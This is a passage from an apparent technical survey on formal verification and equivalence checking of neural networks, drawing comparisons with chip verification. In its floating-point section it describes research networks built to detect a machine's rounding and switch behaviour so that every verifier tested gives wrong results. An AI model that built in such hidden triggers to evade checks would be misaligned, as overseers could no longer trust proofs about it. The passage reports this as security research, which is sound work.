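One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may not be a breakthrough, because almost none of the benchmark's problems have known counterexamples, so it is unlikely to catch a verifier that wrongly reports a proof. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and NeuralSAT received 94. Verifiers are large programs with their own bugs, and the organisers eventually want them to write out proofs that a separate program can check,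 as the SAT solver Kissat already does for circuits.

Another benchmark uses Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons while computing the same function. The two best tools solved all 120 problems, while a deliberately simple tool without branch and bound solved 52. How hard a property is to prove therefore depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself, as is also true of multipliers.

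Current language models are far larger than any network in the competition. The largest model in Han and colleagues' study of modularity has 123 billion parameters, about 900 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 1.6 million times as many as the small vision transformers. The competition includes a sentence classifier, but a separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the property covers only the 4,000-parameter network that classifies the list. The classifier's developers generated paraphrases of each sentence and found the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The proof covers every list in the box, but another paraphrase could produce a list outside it.

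These results support the prediction that the computation needed to prove properties of a whole network grows quickly, though the architecture and the size of the region can matter more than the number of parameters.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. So adding 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216 gives 0, while adding the 1 last gives 1. Different chips and software libraries can add numbers in different orders, and the order can vary between runs.

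A malicious developer could build this sum into a network and use the result to switch on different behaviour. In a proof over real numbers, the sum would always be 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of operations on the machine running them and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier the researchers tested gave wrong results for these networks. Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but this doesn't help if the network runs on a machine that rounds differently.

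Szász and colleagues designed their networks to deceive, so their results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Rounding errors are usually tiny, and a proof with a comfortable margin will probably still hold despite them. But some problems in practice lack that margin, and the 2026 competition changed its rules because of them. The judges now run each claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the counterexample breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

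An equivalence checker for chips avoids this problem because the RTL and the netlist both specify exact bits. A verifier could in principle do the same for a network by including every rounding step and treating the whole calculation as a logic circuit. But then every multiplication by a weight would become a multiplier circuit, one of the hardest cases for equivalence checking, and VGG-16 does about 15 billion multiplications per image. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about the deployed network are significantly harder to compute than guarantees that assume real-number arithmetic.

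### Splitting a network into pieces

If a network is too large to verify at once, a verifier can try to split it. Assume-guarantee reasoning proves something about each piece, on an assumption about what the piece receives from the others. For a network that computes *f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)), the rule is as follows. If

*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) is in *A* for all *x* in *X*, and

*f*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) satisfies *P* for all *y* in *A*,

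then *f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)) satisfies *P* for all *x* in *X*.

This resembles the rule for a cut point, with a set *A* in place of a signal that two designs share. A larger *A* makes the first proof easier and the second harder. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies such rules to systems that contain a network and describes finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge.

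In the example of relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*), suppose the cut comes just before the addition, and call the two signals there *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>. If *A* only requires each to lie between 0 and 1, the second half could output 2, so the proof that the output stays below 1.5 fails. Adding the condition *y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1 to *A* fixes this. Reda and Salem's equivalence checker similarly added known relations between cut points. But a layer with 4,000 activations has about 8 million pairs that might be related, and the important relations may involve many activations at once. Engineers usually choose the interface between two blocks of a chip so that a short description is enough, but nobody chose the interfaces between a network's layers with this in mind.

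*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proposes a scheme of this kind for language models. It starts with a box that contains a sentence and its variants with synonyms. For each block of the model (an attention layer and an MLP), a verifier would compute a set that contains every possible output. If that set fits inside the box that the next block's proof assumed, the two proofs can be combined. If it doesn't, one can spend more computation on a tighter output set, enlarge the next box and redo the later proofs, or retrain the block so that its output varies less.

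The scheme doesn't yet work for a whole model. To interpret language models, researchers use sparse networks as replacements for their layers. Ladner and Althoff proved bounds on how much these replacements can differ from the original layers, for individual layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and of several newer models. They proved the bounds only for inputs within boxes built from activations they had observed, not from everything the earlier layers could produce. At layer 6 of GPT-2, these boxes were about a fifth of the size needed to join the proofs for individual layers.

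Better verifiers may not be enough, because the property may be false. GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed for 21 percent of the sentences in which Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same, but no verifier can prove that the prediction never changes for those sentences.

### Compact proofs

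Understanding how a network works might let someone prove more about it with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The task was to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove a lower bound on each transformer's accuracy over all 64<sup>4</sup> (about 17 million) possible inputs, rather than a property of the inputs near one example.

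The transformers learned to give the largest number most of the attention. Each step up in a number's value multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, and the attention head copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such transformers and wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
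|---|---|---|
| Run the transformer on every input | 2<sup>47</sup> (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, keeping track of a shared variable | 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without keeping track of it | 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

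The second strategy relies on a theorem about transformers of this shape. To show that the transformer gets 5, 9, 2, 7 right, it is enough to show that it is right whenever the largest number is 9, the last is 7, and the others come from 9, 7 and either 5 or 2, but not both. This cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

The strategies that need less computation don't check three numbers together. They find the worst case for each part of the transformer separately and add the results, which loses correlations just as bound propagation does. Suppose one part contributes *y* and another contributes −*y* + *z*, where *y* lies between 0 and 10 and *z* between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1, but adding the separate worst cases gives a bound of −10.1, because the first part's worst case has *y* = 0 and the second's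 has *y* = 10. Gross and colleagues take the second part's average over *z*, which is −*y*, and move it into the first part. The first part becomes *y* − *y* = 0, the second becomes *z*, and the bound is −0.1. This doubled the accuracy they could prove with about the same amount of computation.

More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. Some of the proofs assume that the attention scores depend only on how large each number is. This is nearly true, since the component of the scores that represents size is about 620 times stronger than the next one. The transformers that fit this assumption best generally had the tightest bounds for proofs of the same length.

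The small remainder caused the most trouble. The table of attention scores is a product of several tables of weights, each of which is also close to a simple one. Gross and colleagues tried to replace each table with its simple version and allow for the errors. The errors hardly add up in the actual transformer, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. To show that the errors don't add up, they had to multiply the tables out, which was the computation they wanted to avoid. This supports the prediction that explanations shorten proofs only where the leftover interactions are small. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

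Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared explanations of networks trained on a kind of abstract multiplication, and an improved explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied a network with an MLP, a component missing from the transformers that find the largest number. It aimed for a proof that requires computation proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than the number of weights times the number of inputs, as running the network on every input does.

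In all of these cases a person had to write the proof strategy for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to produce one automatically from a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. If ε<sub>*n*</sub> is the largest error of this description at layer *n*, then

ε<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ *K*ε<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *e*<sub>*n*</sub>,

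where *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify an error and *e*<sub>*n*</sub> is the new error the layer adds. Much of *e*<sub>*n*</sub> comes from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof first treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered.

In tests on language models trained to write simple stories, the main one with 33 million parameters, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. On average, the strongest feature in an ordinary crosscoder accounted for only 30 percent of the total effect of features on a neuron. Penalising the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80 percent, but also increased the error in reconstructing the activations by 20 percent. The remaining interactions are smaller, but not yet small enough for a useful bound through all the layers.

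### Finding proofs and the length of proofs

AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check, such as the Lean proofs behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. They also help verify neural networks. Ladner and Althoff used AI to translate their own proofs into Lean. A small team at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write a verification tool, Vibecheck, over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

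Whether this makes it possible to prove properties of large networks depends on which part of a proof is the obstacle. A compact proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program, given any network of the right shape, outputs a number no higher than that network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running the program on one network. The argument is fairly short and takes ingenuity, so AI can help a great deal with it. The record is long, and the network's structure limits how short it can be.

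In the worst case, some true properties of ReLU networks have no proof of polynomial length unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt. A ReLU network can encode any 3-SAT formula, so if every true property had a short proof, there would be a short proof that each unsolvable formula has no solution. This limit applies to human and AI provers alike. But the worst case is a poor guide to how hard chips are to verify, and it may be a poor guide for trained networks too.

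The crosscoder result suggests that there are obstacles besides finding proofs, since the method needs no handwritten strategy for each task and still proves nothing useful about a whole model. This limitation could be specific to this way of dividing up a network, and AI systems could search many others. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers would be a good test. The best human-written strategies prove about 95 percent accuracy with 34 million operations, or 70 percent with 2 million. If an AI system could prove 95 percent with 2 million, the obstacle would have been a lack of ingenuity, at least for these networks. Failure would be weaker evidence, because showing that no short proof exists is usually much harder than finding one.

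## Checking that two networks compute the same function

One network can serve as the specification for another, as a chip's RTL does for its netlist, so proving that two image classifiers agree doesn't require a formal definition of a cat.

Two networks *f* and *g* can be "the same" over a region *X* of inputs in several senses:

- Exact equivalence means that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*.
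- Equivalence within a tolerance ε means that |*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) − *g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)| ≤ ε for every *x* in *X* and every output *i*.
- Agreement on the top class means that *f* and *g* give their highest score to the same class for every *x* in *X*.

A small tolerance doesn't guarantee agreement on the top class. If one classifier scores "cat" 2.00 and "dog" 1.99, and the other scores "cat" 1.99 and "dog" 2.00, each score differs by only 0.01 but the classifiers choose different animals. Conversely, scores of 10 and 0 lead to the same choice as scores of 100 and 0, although the top scores are 90 apart.

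Teuber, Kern and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) that checking whether two ReLU networks always agree on the top class is coNP-complete. Researchers already knew that the same holds for checking whether the outputs match within a tolerance. In the worst case, comparing networks is therefore about as hard as comparing circuits. In practice, the difficulty of comparing circuits depends on how much structure the two designs share, and the same seems to be true of networks.

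### One network, two implementations

A language model with 405 billion weights doesn't fit on one graphics processor, so engineers split it across many. Suppose a neuron has to add 1, 2, 3 and 4. One processor adds the first two numbers and gets 3, and another adds the last two and gets 7. The processors then exchange these partial sums and add them to get 10, a step called all-reduce. If a programmer leaves this step out, one processor continues with 3 and the other with 7. The program doesn't crash, but the model performs worse. Ordinary tests can miss the mistake because splitting a sum also changes the rounding, and engineers may attribute the difference to rounding.

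*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao et al., 2025) proves that a model split across devices is equivalent to the version written for a single device. The tool divides both versions into stages, and a solver checks each stage separately. The proofs combine the same way as proofs at cut points in a circuit. The tool doesn't need to search for the cut points, because the program that split the model recorded where it put each piece.

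Each stage may still contain millions of numbers. But a matrix multiplication applies the same formula to every entry of its output, so Lu and colleagues shrink the matrices, sometimes to a width of two, and prove that the result also holds at full size. They took 8 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, on 8,192 processors, and 9 hours to verify one for training DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 processors. Each plan covers a complete training step, including the weight updates.

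Other tools use graph rewriting. They represent each version as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplications, and apply rules that say when two expressions are always equal. One such rule covers the split sum above. If *X* consists of a left half *X*<sub>1</sub> and a right half *X*<sub>2</sub>, and *W* of a top half *W*<sub>1</sub> and a bottom half *W*<sub>2</sub>, then

*XW* = *X*<sub>1</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>2</sub>.

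The tool keeps all the expressions it has proved equal in one class. When two identical operators have inputs in the same classes, their outputs must be equal, so the tool merges those as well. If the final outputs end up in the same class, the two versions are equivalent. Structural hashing of circuits works similarly but without the rules.

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in a tool called Scalify. Scalify splits the graphs between layers, and when a layer has the same structure as an earlier one, it reuses the earlier result. On an ordinary six-core computer, it verified the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in 2 minutes and 37 seconds. That isn't directly comparable with the 8 hours above, because Scalify checked only the computation for running the model, not for training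 it. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on a model of this size, which doesn't match the time Lu and colleagues report.

*It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, Entangle, that goes through the original graph one operator at a time. For each operator, it looks for a way to reconstruct the output from the split version by only rearranging and adding numbers. If it can't find one, it reports that operator, which helps the programmer find the bug. One bug at ByteDance involved a product *XA*. The programmers had split *X* into two groups of rows and *A* into two groups of columns. The processors computed *X*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub> but not *X*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub>, so half of the product was missing. The intermediate results still had the expected sizes,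 so checking the sizes would not have revealed the bug.

Comparing two separately written programs for the same model is harder. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people treat as the reference, with the versions in vLLM, a library that runs them faster. In GPT-2, for example, the two libraries use different operators for the same multiplication, and one stores the weights with rows and columns swapped relative to the other. Writing a rule by hand for every such difference would take too long.

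Their tool, Emerge, finds the rules itself. It runs both programs on the same input and looks for intermediate results with nearly the same values. It then proposes a general rule to explain the match and tries to prove the rule with a solver. SAT sweeping also uses matching values to decide what to try to prove. But where the solver can't handle an operator, Emerge accepts the rule if it passes random tests. Across five models, the solver proved 64 of the 86 rules that Emerge used. The other 22 passed only tests, so the final result depends partly on testing. Many of those 22 concern attention, which vLLM computes in a single optimised routine that the solver can't analyse.

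| Tool | Versions compared | Largest test reported | Time | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | One device and many, in training | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | 9 hours | All 14 reproduced bugs |
| Scalify | One device and 32 processor cores, in use | Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 2 min 37 s | 17 of 19 reproduced bugs, 5 new |
| Entangle | One device and up to 8 | Up to 8 layers of GPT and Llama 3 | Up to about 4 min | 9 real bugs, 1 of them new |
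| Emerge | Transformers and vLLM | Mistral, 12 billion weights | 5 min 50 s | 10 of 13 known bugs, 8 new |

Scalify and Entangle can fail to prove that a correct version is correct, much as a cut point can cause a false negative. Emerge examines only the parts of a program that its test inputs reach, so it missed two of the known bugs. TrainVerify's proofs use real-number arithmetic, so they don't cover rounding. The advantage is that a missing all-reduce can't be mistaken for rounding error.

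These models are thousands of times larger than VGG-16, the largest network in the verification competition. The proofs are feasible because they don't depend on what the network has learned. The rule for splitting *XW* holds for any weights, so the same proof would work for a network with random weights. Scalify's running time grows with the number of layers but not with the size of the matrices. These tools match operators and layers defined by engineers, rather than neurons or features learned in training.

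### From PyTorch to gates

All of these tools treat the operators themselves as correct. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EquivFusion*, compared one operator with an actual circuit. They started from the dot product in PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks. For two vectors of two numbers each, it is

*a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>.

They also wrote RTL for the same calculation, with 8-bit integer inputs, and synthesised it into a netlist of gates. Their tool translated the PyTorch program and the netlist into a common form, joined them in a miter and passed the miter to a solver. When the output was 8 bits wide, the solver proved the program and the netlist equivalent for all 2<sup>32</sup> inputs.

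With a 32-bit output, the check found a counterexample. The circuit sign-extended its intermediate results, filling the extra bits with copies of the sign bit, and the PyTorch version didn't do this in the same way. The number −1 is 11111111 in eight bits. Sign extension keeps it at −1 in 32 bits, but filling the extra bits with zeros makes it 255. The lowest eight bits are the same either way, so the first check didn't reveal the difference.

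This proof covers exact bits, unlike the proofs about whole models, but it covers only two multiplications, and VGG-16 needs billions for each image. An engineer could in principle verify each kind of operator down to the gates and then combine the proofs using graph rewriting. The optimised attention routines that Emerge could only test are among the operators that would still need proofs.

### A network and its compressed copy

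Engineers often compress a network before using it in a phone or a car. Quantisation rounds its weights to fewer digits, and pruning removes some weights or neurons. Both change the outputs slightly, so the original and compressed networks are usually not exactly equivalent, and the aim is to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance.

One could join the two networks into a single network that outputs *f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*) and give it to an ordinary verifier. But the verifier approximates each half separately, so it may fail to rule out a difference where there is none, as with the two neurons that both compute relu(*x*). In a deep network these errors build up.

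Differential verification, which the tool ReluDiff introduced in 2020, instead bounds the difference between matching neurons at every layer. Suppose a layer has weights *W* in the original and *W*′ in the copy, and receives *x* and *x*′. Leaving out the constants, its outputs differ by

*Wx* − *W*′*x*′ = *W*(*x* − *x*′) + (*W* − *W*′)*x*′.

The term *W*(*x* − *x*′) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (*W* − *W*′)*x*′ is the difference that this layer adds. Suppose quantisation changes a weight from 0.73 to 0.75, and both networks have the same input, which lies between 0 and 10. The original's output minus the copy's is then −0.02*x*′, which is between −0.2 and 0. A tool that bounds each output separately, without using the fact that the inputs are equal, gets 0 to 7.3 for the original and 0 to 7.5 for the copy, so it can show only that the difference lies between −7.5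 and 7.3.

A ReLU can't increase the difference between the two networks' values, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. If the networks are identical, the difference starts at 0 and stays there. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through a small example of this, in which bounding the two copies separately fails to prove that they are equal.

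Teuber and colleagues built a faster tool of this kind, VeryDiff. Its median speedup was more than 10 in eight of nine comparisons on equivalence within a tolerance, and 4.5 in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, it was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, the winner of the verification competition.

VeryDiff's method didn't help to prove agreement on the top class. Near the boundary between two classes, the original's top two scores are almost equal, so even a tiny difference could change the winner. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original is confident. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. For a class to have a probability of at least δ, its score must exceed every other score by at least

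ln(δ / (1 − δ)),

which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If compression changes every score by less than 1.1, no other class can overtake the winner. On this property, VeryDiff proved more than four times as many cases as α,β-CROWN. The proofs can also cover much more of the input space than a small region around one picture. They say nothing about inputs on which the original is unsure, however, and a network can be confident and wrong.

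Pruning causes an additional problem, because removing a neuron leaves the matching neuron in the original network with nothing to be compared to. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) fills the gap with a dummy neuron that always outputs 0, but the difference at that position is then the original neuron's whole activation instead of a small rounding error. *MUC-G4* (2025) tries to reuse parts of a proof about the original network. It found that quantised networks mostly kept the same neurons on and off, so much of the old proof still applied, whereas pruning could make the neurons less similar and the search require more computation.

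Li and colleagues also think that requiring two networks to agree within the tolerance on every input is often too strict. One compressed network might exceed the tolerance on 0.5 percent of inputs and another on 10 percent, and both would fail the same test. Their tool instead proves that the networks agree within the tolerance on at least a certain share of the inputs in a region. The guaranteed share can be far below the true one. In one of their illustrations, the output difference for an input *x* between −1 and 1 lies between 0.09*x* − 0.45 and 0.03*x* + 0.40. Direct calculation shows that the difference stays within 0.5 for at least 78 percent of inputs, but the usual inequality guarantees only 13.9 percent and theirs 23.6 percent. Such a guarantee also depends on how often each input occurs, so it offers little protection against someone who searches for inputs that exceed the tolerance.

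The networks in these experiments are small. Li and colleagues used the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and classifiers for small images. Here the proof depends on the weights' actual values and on which neurons are on, so it can't use the shortcuts that work for a 405-billion-weight model.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished network further on new examples, also leaves each neuron in its place, so the same method applies. But people usually fine-tune a network to change what it does. To prove that nothing else changed, someone would have to specify the inputs on which the behaviour should stay the same. For a language model, that may be as hard as writing a specification from scratch.

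### Two networks trained separately

If two networks start from different random weights, the tenth neuron in one has no particular relation to the tenth neuron in the other. Suppose network A computes

*h*<sub>1</sub> = relu(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *h*<sub>2</sub> = relu(*x*<sub>2</sub>), output = 2*h*<sub>1</sub> + 3*h*<sub>2</sub>,

and network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = relu(*x*<sub>2</sub>), *h*<sub>2</sub> = relu(*x*<sub>1</sub>), output = 3*h*<sub>1</sub> + 2*h*<sub>2</sub>.

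Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons compute the same function, but a tool that compares neurons by position will find large differences. Running both networks on the same few inputs shows which neurons correspond.

| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | A's *h*<sub>1</sub> | A's *h*<sub>2</sub> | B's *h*<sub>1</sub> | B's *h*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
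| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

On all three inputs, A's first neuron has the same activation as B's second, and A's second has the same activation as B's first. Swapping B's neurons makes its weights identical to A's, which proves that the networks are equivalent on every input. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 4 × 10<sup>2567</sup> possible orders, but matching neurons by their activations avoids trying them one by one.

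Two networks can compute the same function without having any matching neurons, just as differently built multipliers can lack matching internal signals. For inputs that are never negative, a network with hidden neurons relu(*x*<sub>1</sub>) and relu(*x*<sub>2</sub>) can add them to get *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>. Another network can get the same output by taking a third of the sum of relu(*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub>) and relu(2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>), but neither of its neurons equals a neuron in the first network. In this example, each neuron is a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, so a change of variables would reveal the correspondence. In networks with several nonlinear layers, the neurons may not be related even this simply.

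Real networks seem to fall in between. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared image classifiers trained from different starting weights. Some features appeared reliably in several networks and others did not. Groups of neurons often represented similar information but divided it differently among individual neurons, as in the example with mixtures. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) compared five language models that differed only in their random starting point. Over 100 million tokens of text, only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently had a counterpart active on the same inputs.

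Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) report more similarity in *Git Re-Basin*. They reordered the neurons of one image classifier to match another's as closely as possible, then averaged the two networks' weights. For some pairs, the averaged network's error was about as low as the originals', which would be surprising if the originals had little in common. But this worked best in very wide networks, and networks with similar average error can still give different answers to the same input.

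The best evidence that different networks share a method comes from the small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers. One explanation fitted all 151 reasonably well, although their weights differed. Someone could perhaps compare two such networks by proving that each follows the explanation, much as ReVEAL compares an optimised multiplier with a template. This would require an explanation exact enough for a proof, which most networks lack.

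A more basic obstacle is that separately trained networks rarely compute the same function. Two correct multipliers must agree on every input, but two classifiers that are each 95 percent accurate could disagree on up to 10 percent of their test pictures. No checker can prove an equivalence that doesn't hold, so failure to prove such networks equivalent isn't good evidence that their internal structure caused the failure.

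With that reservation, the results fit the prediction that equivalence checking works when one network is made from the other through small changes. Shared structure matters much more than size. Tools can compare two versions of a model with hundreds of billions of weights, because the weights stay the same and engineers defined the operators. In a compressed copy, the neurons still correspond to the original's but the weights differ, and proofs work only for small networks. In separately trained networks, most neurons have no known counterpart, so differential verification lacks the matching neurons it needs to begin.

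### When the original is wrong

An equivalence proof shows that two networks compute the same function, but it doesn't show that the function is the intended one. Lu and colleagues explicitly assume that the single-device model, which TrainVerify uses as the specification, does what its designers want.

That assumption can fail even for widely used software. Zhan and colleagues found that both Transformers and vLLM ignored a setting for scaling GPT-2's attention when they used certain fast attention routines. Emerge detected the error because the scaling was missing from only one of the two programs it compared. If both had omitted it, they would have matched.

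Errors that a network learned in training are harder to catch this way, because every faithful copy has them too. Suppose a classifier is 95 percent confident that a certain stop sign is a speed limit sign, and a proof shows that its compressed copy gives the same answer whenever the original is at least 90 percent confident. The copy must then misread the sign as well.

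## Training networks whose parts can be checked

Proving that a copy of a network matches the original doesn't fix faults in the original. Another option is to train the original under constraints that let people analyse its parts. Chip designers make this kind of choice when they follow design rules and use standard cells, which take up more area than hand-optimised circuits.

Training a network so that its parts can be checked can have three different benefits, which people often treat as one. A part is readable if a person can describe what it does. It is isolated if changing or removing it affects only the behaviour it is responsible for. A part or a whole network is verified if a proof shows that it has some property for every allowed input. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a neuron with a clear meaning can still influence everything after it, and a solver can prove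 a property of a network even if nobody understands any of its neurons.

### Binarised networks

In a binarised neural network, every weight and activation is either −1 or +1. A neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Each product is +1 if the input equals the weight and −1 if it doesn't, so a neuron with five inputs outputs +1 exactly when at least three of them match their weights. A single logic gate can do each multiplication, and counting the matches is enough to determine the sign of the sum.

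The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so a training program can't use its slope to decide which way to adjust a weight. Training programs usually get around this by keeping a real-valued copy of each weight. They use only the copy's sign when running the network, but adjust the copy as if the sign function had a nonzero slope.

A trained binarized network is a logic circuit, so a SAT solver can check it exactly. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) do this. The network's sums are whole numbers, so rounding can't invalidate the proof, and the solver doesn't have to handle the multiplier circuits that an exact check of an ordinary network would need. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) builds the counting rules for these sums into a solver that also writes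 out a proof for a separate program to check.

But two-valued weights don't guarantee an easy proof. Even the winner of the 2026 verification competition didn't solve all the problems on mostly two-valued traffic-sign classifiers.

In *From Constraints to Causality*, Chan, Tarraf and colleagues (2026) wanted to show how a binarised network reaches its answer, as well as whether it has a given property. They translated a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place at each step of the computation. The network has only four possible inputs, so they checked them all.

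| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | Neuron 1: sum, output | Neuron 2: sum, output | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +2, +1 | −2, −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −2, −1 | +2, +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | −1 |

Changing *x*<sub>2</sub> from −1 to +1 in the first row reverses the final output. Neuron 1's sum rises from 0 to +2 but its output stays the same, just as a disturbance within a logic gate's noise margin doesn't change the gate's output. Neuron 2's sum falls from 0 to −2, which flips its output and with it the final output. A binarised neuron therefore restores its signal, but it has no forbidden range between its two outputs. When its sum is right at the threshold, the smallest change in the input can flip its output.

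The table also depends on how the sign of 0 is defined. The paper first defines it as −1, but the network and the Petri net both use +1. With −1, all four final outputs would be reversed. Comparing the Petri net with the network can't show which value the designer intended, because both use +1.

Exhaustive checking soon becomes impossible. There are 2<sup>784</sup>, or about 10<sup>236</sup>, possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels. Chan and colleagues note that the number of states to search can grow much faster than the Petri net itself, and that dedicated verifiers are better for checking properties of larger networks.

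### Networks of learned logic gates

A logic gate network replaces neurons with gates. Each gate has two inputs, and training chooses which of the 16 possible two-input functions it computes. The wiring is random and doesn't change.

Training works by small adjustments, but a gate either is an AND gate or it isn't. During training, each gate therefore outputs a weighted average of all 16 functions,

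output = *p*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *b*) + … + *p*<sub>16</sub>*g*<sub>16</sub>(*a*, *b*),

where the shares *p* add up to 1. The program calculates them with softmax from 16 numbers that it can adjust gradually. The signals can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so each function needs a smooth version, such as *ab* for AND. These are the same polynomials that algebraic tools use to verify multipliers. After training, the program keeps only the function with the largest share in each gate.

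This last step can change what the network does. If a gate is 60 percent AND and 40 percent OR, inputs of 1 and 0 give 0.4 during training but 0 once the gate becomes AND. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) is one of several papers on choosing the final gates. The change can make the network less accurate, but it doesn't affect a proof about the final gates.

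Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on tables of personal data, for tasks such as predicting income or credit risk. One property they checked was fairness. If two people differ only in ethnicity, and the network is confident enough about one of them, it should give both the same answer:

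for all *x* and *x*′ that differ only in ethnicity, if conf(*x*) > κ then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′).

Each possible answer has its own group of output gates, and the network picks the answer whose gates output the most 1s. Its confidence is that answer's share of all the 1s. To check the property, Kresse and colleagues gave the solver Kissat two copies of the network and had it search for a pair of people who violate the property, much as an equivalence checker searches a miter. They repeated this with different values of κ to find the lowest one at which no such pair exists. The resulting proof covers every pair of inputs the network can receive, unlike a proof of local robustness.

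The search finished within eight hours for every network on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, German Credit, it ran out of time for most networks with more than 100 gates per layer. The largest networks had only about 900 gates, fewer than a 16-bit multiplier. Adding gates to the output layer slowed the proofs much more than adding them to earlier layers, probably because the confidence depends on counting the output gates. The networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones that earlier studies had tried to verify on the same data, so the constraint barely reduced accuracy on these small tasks.

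A logic gate network literally has cells and a netlist, and on a chip it meets all five conditions for separate checking. But it has no RTL, so nobody knows what its internal signals should be, the way an engineer knows what each carry signal in an adder should be. Each gate can be checked only against its own truth table. Kresse and colleagues could therefore prove something about a whole network without making any part of it readable.

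### Codebooks and restoration

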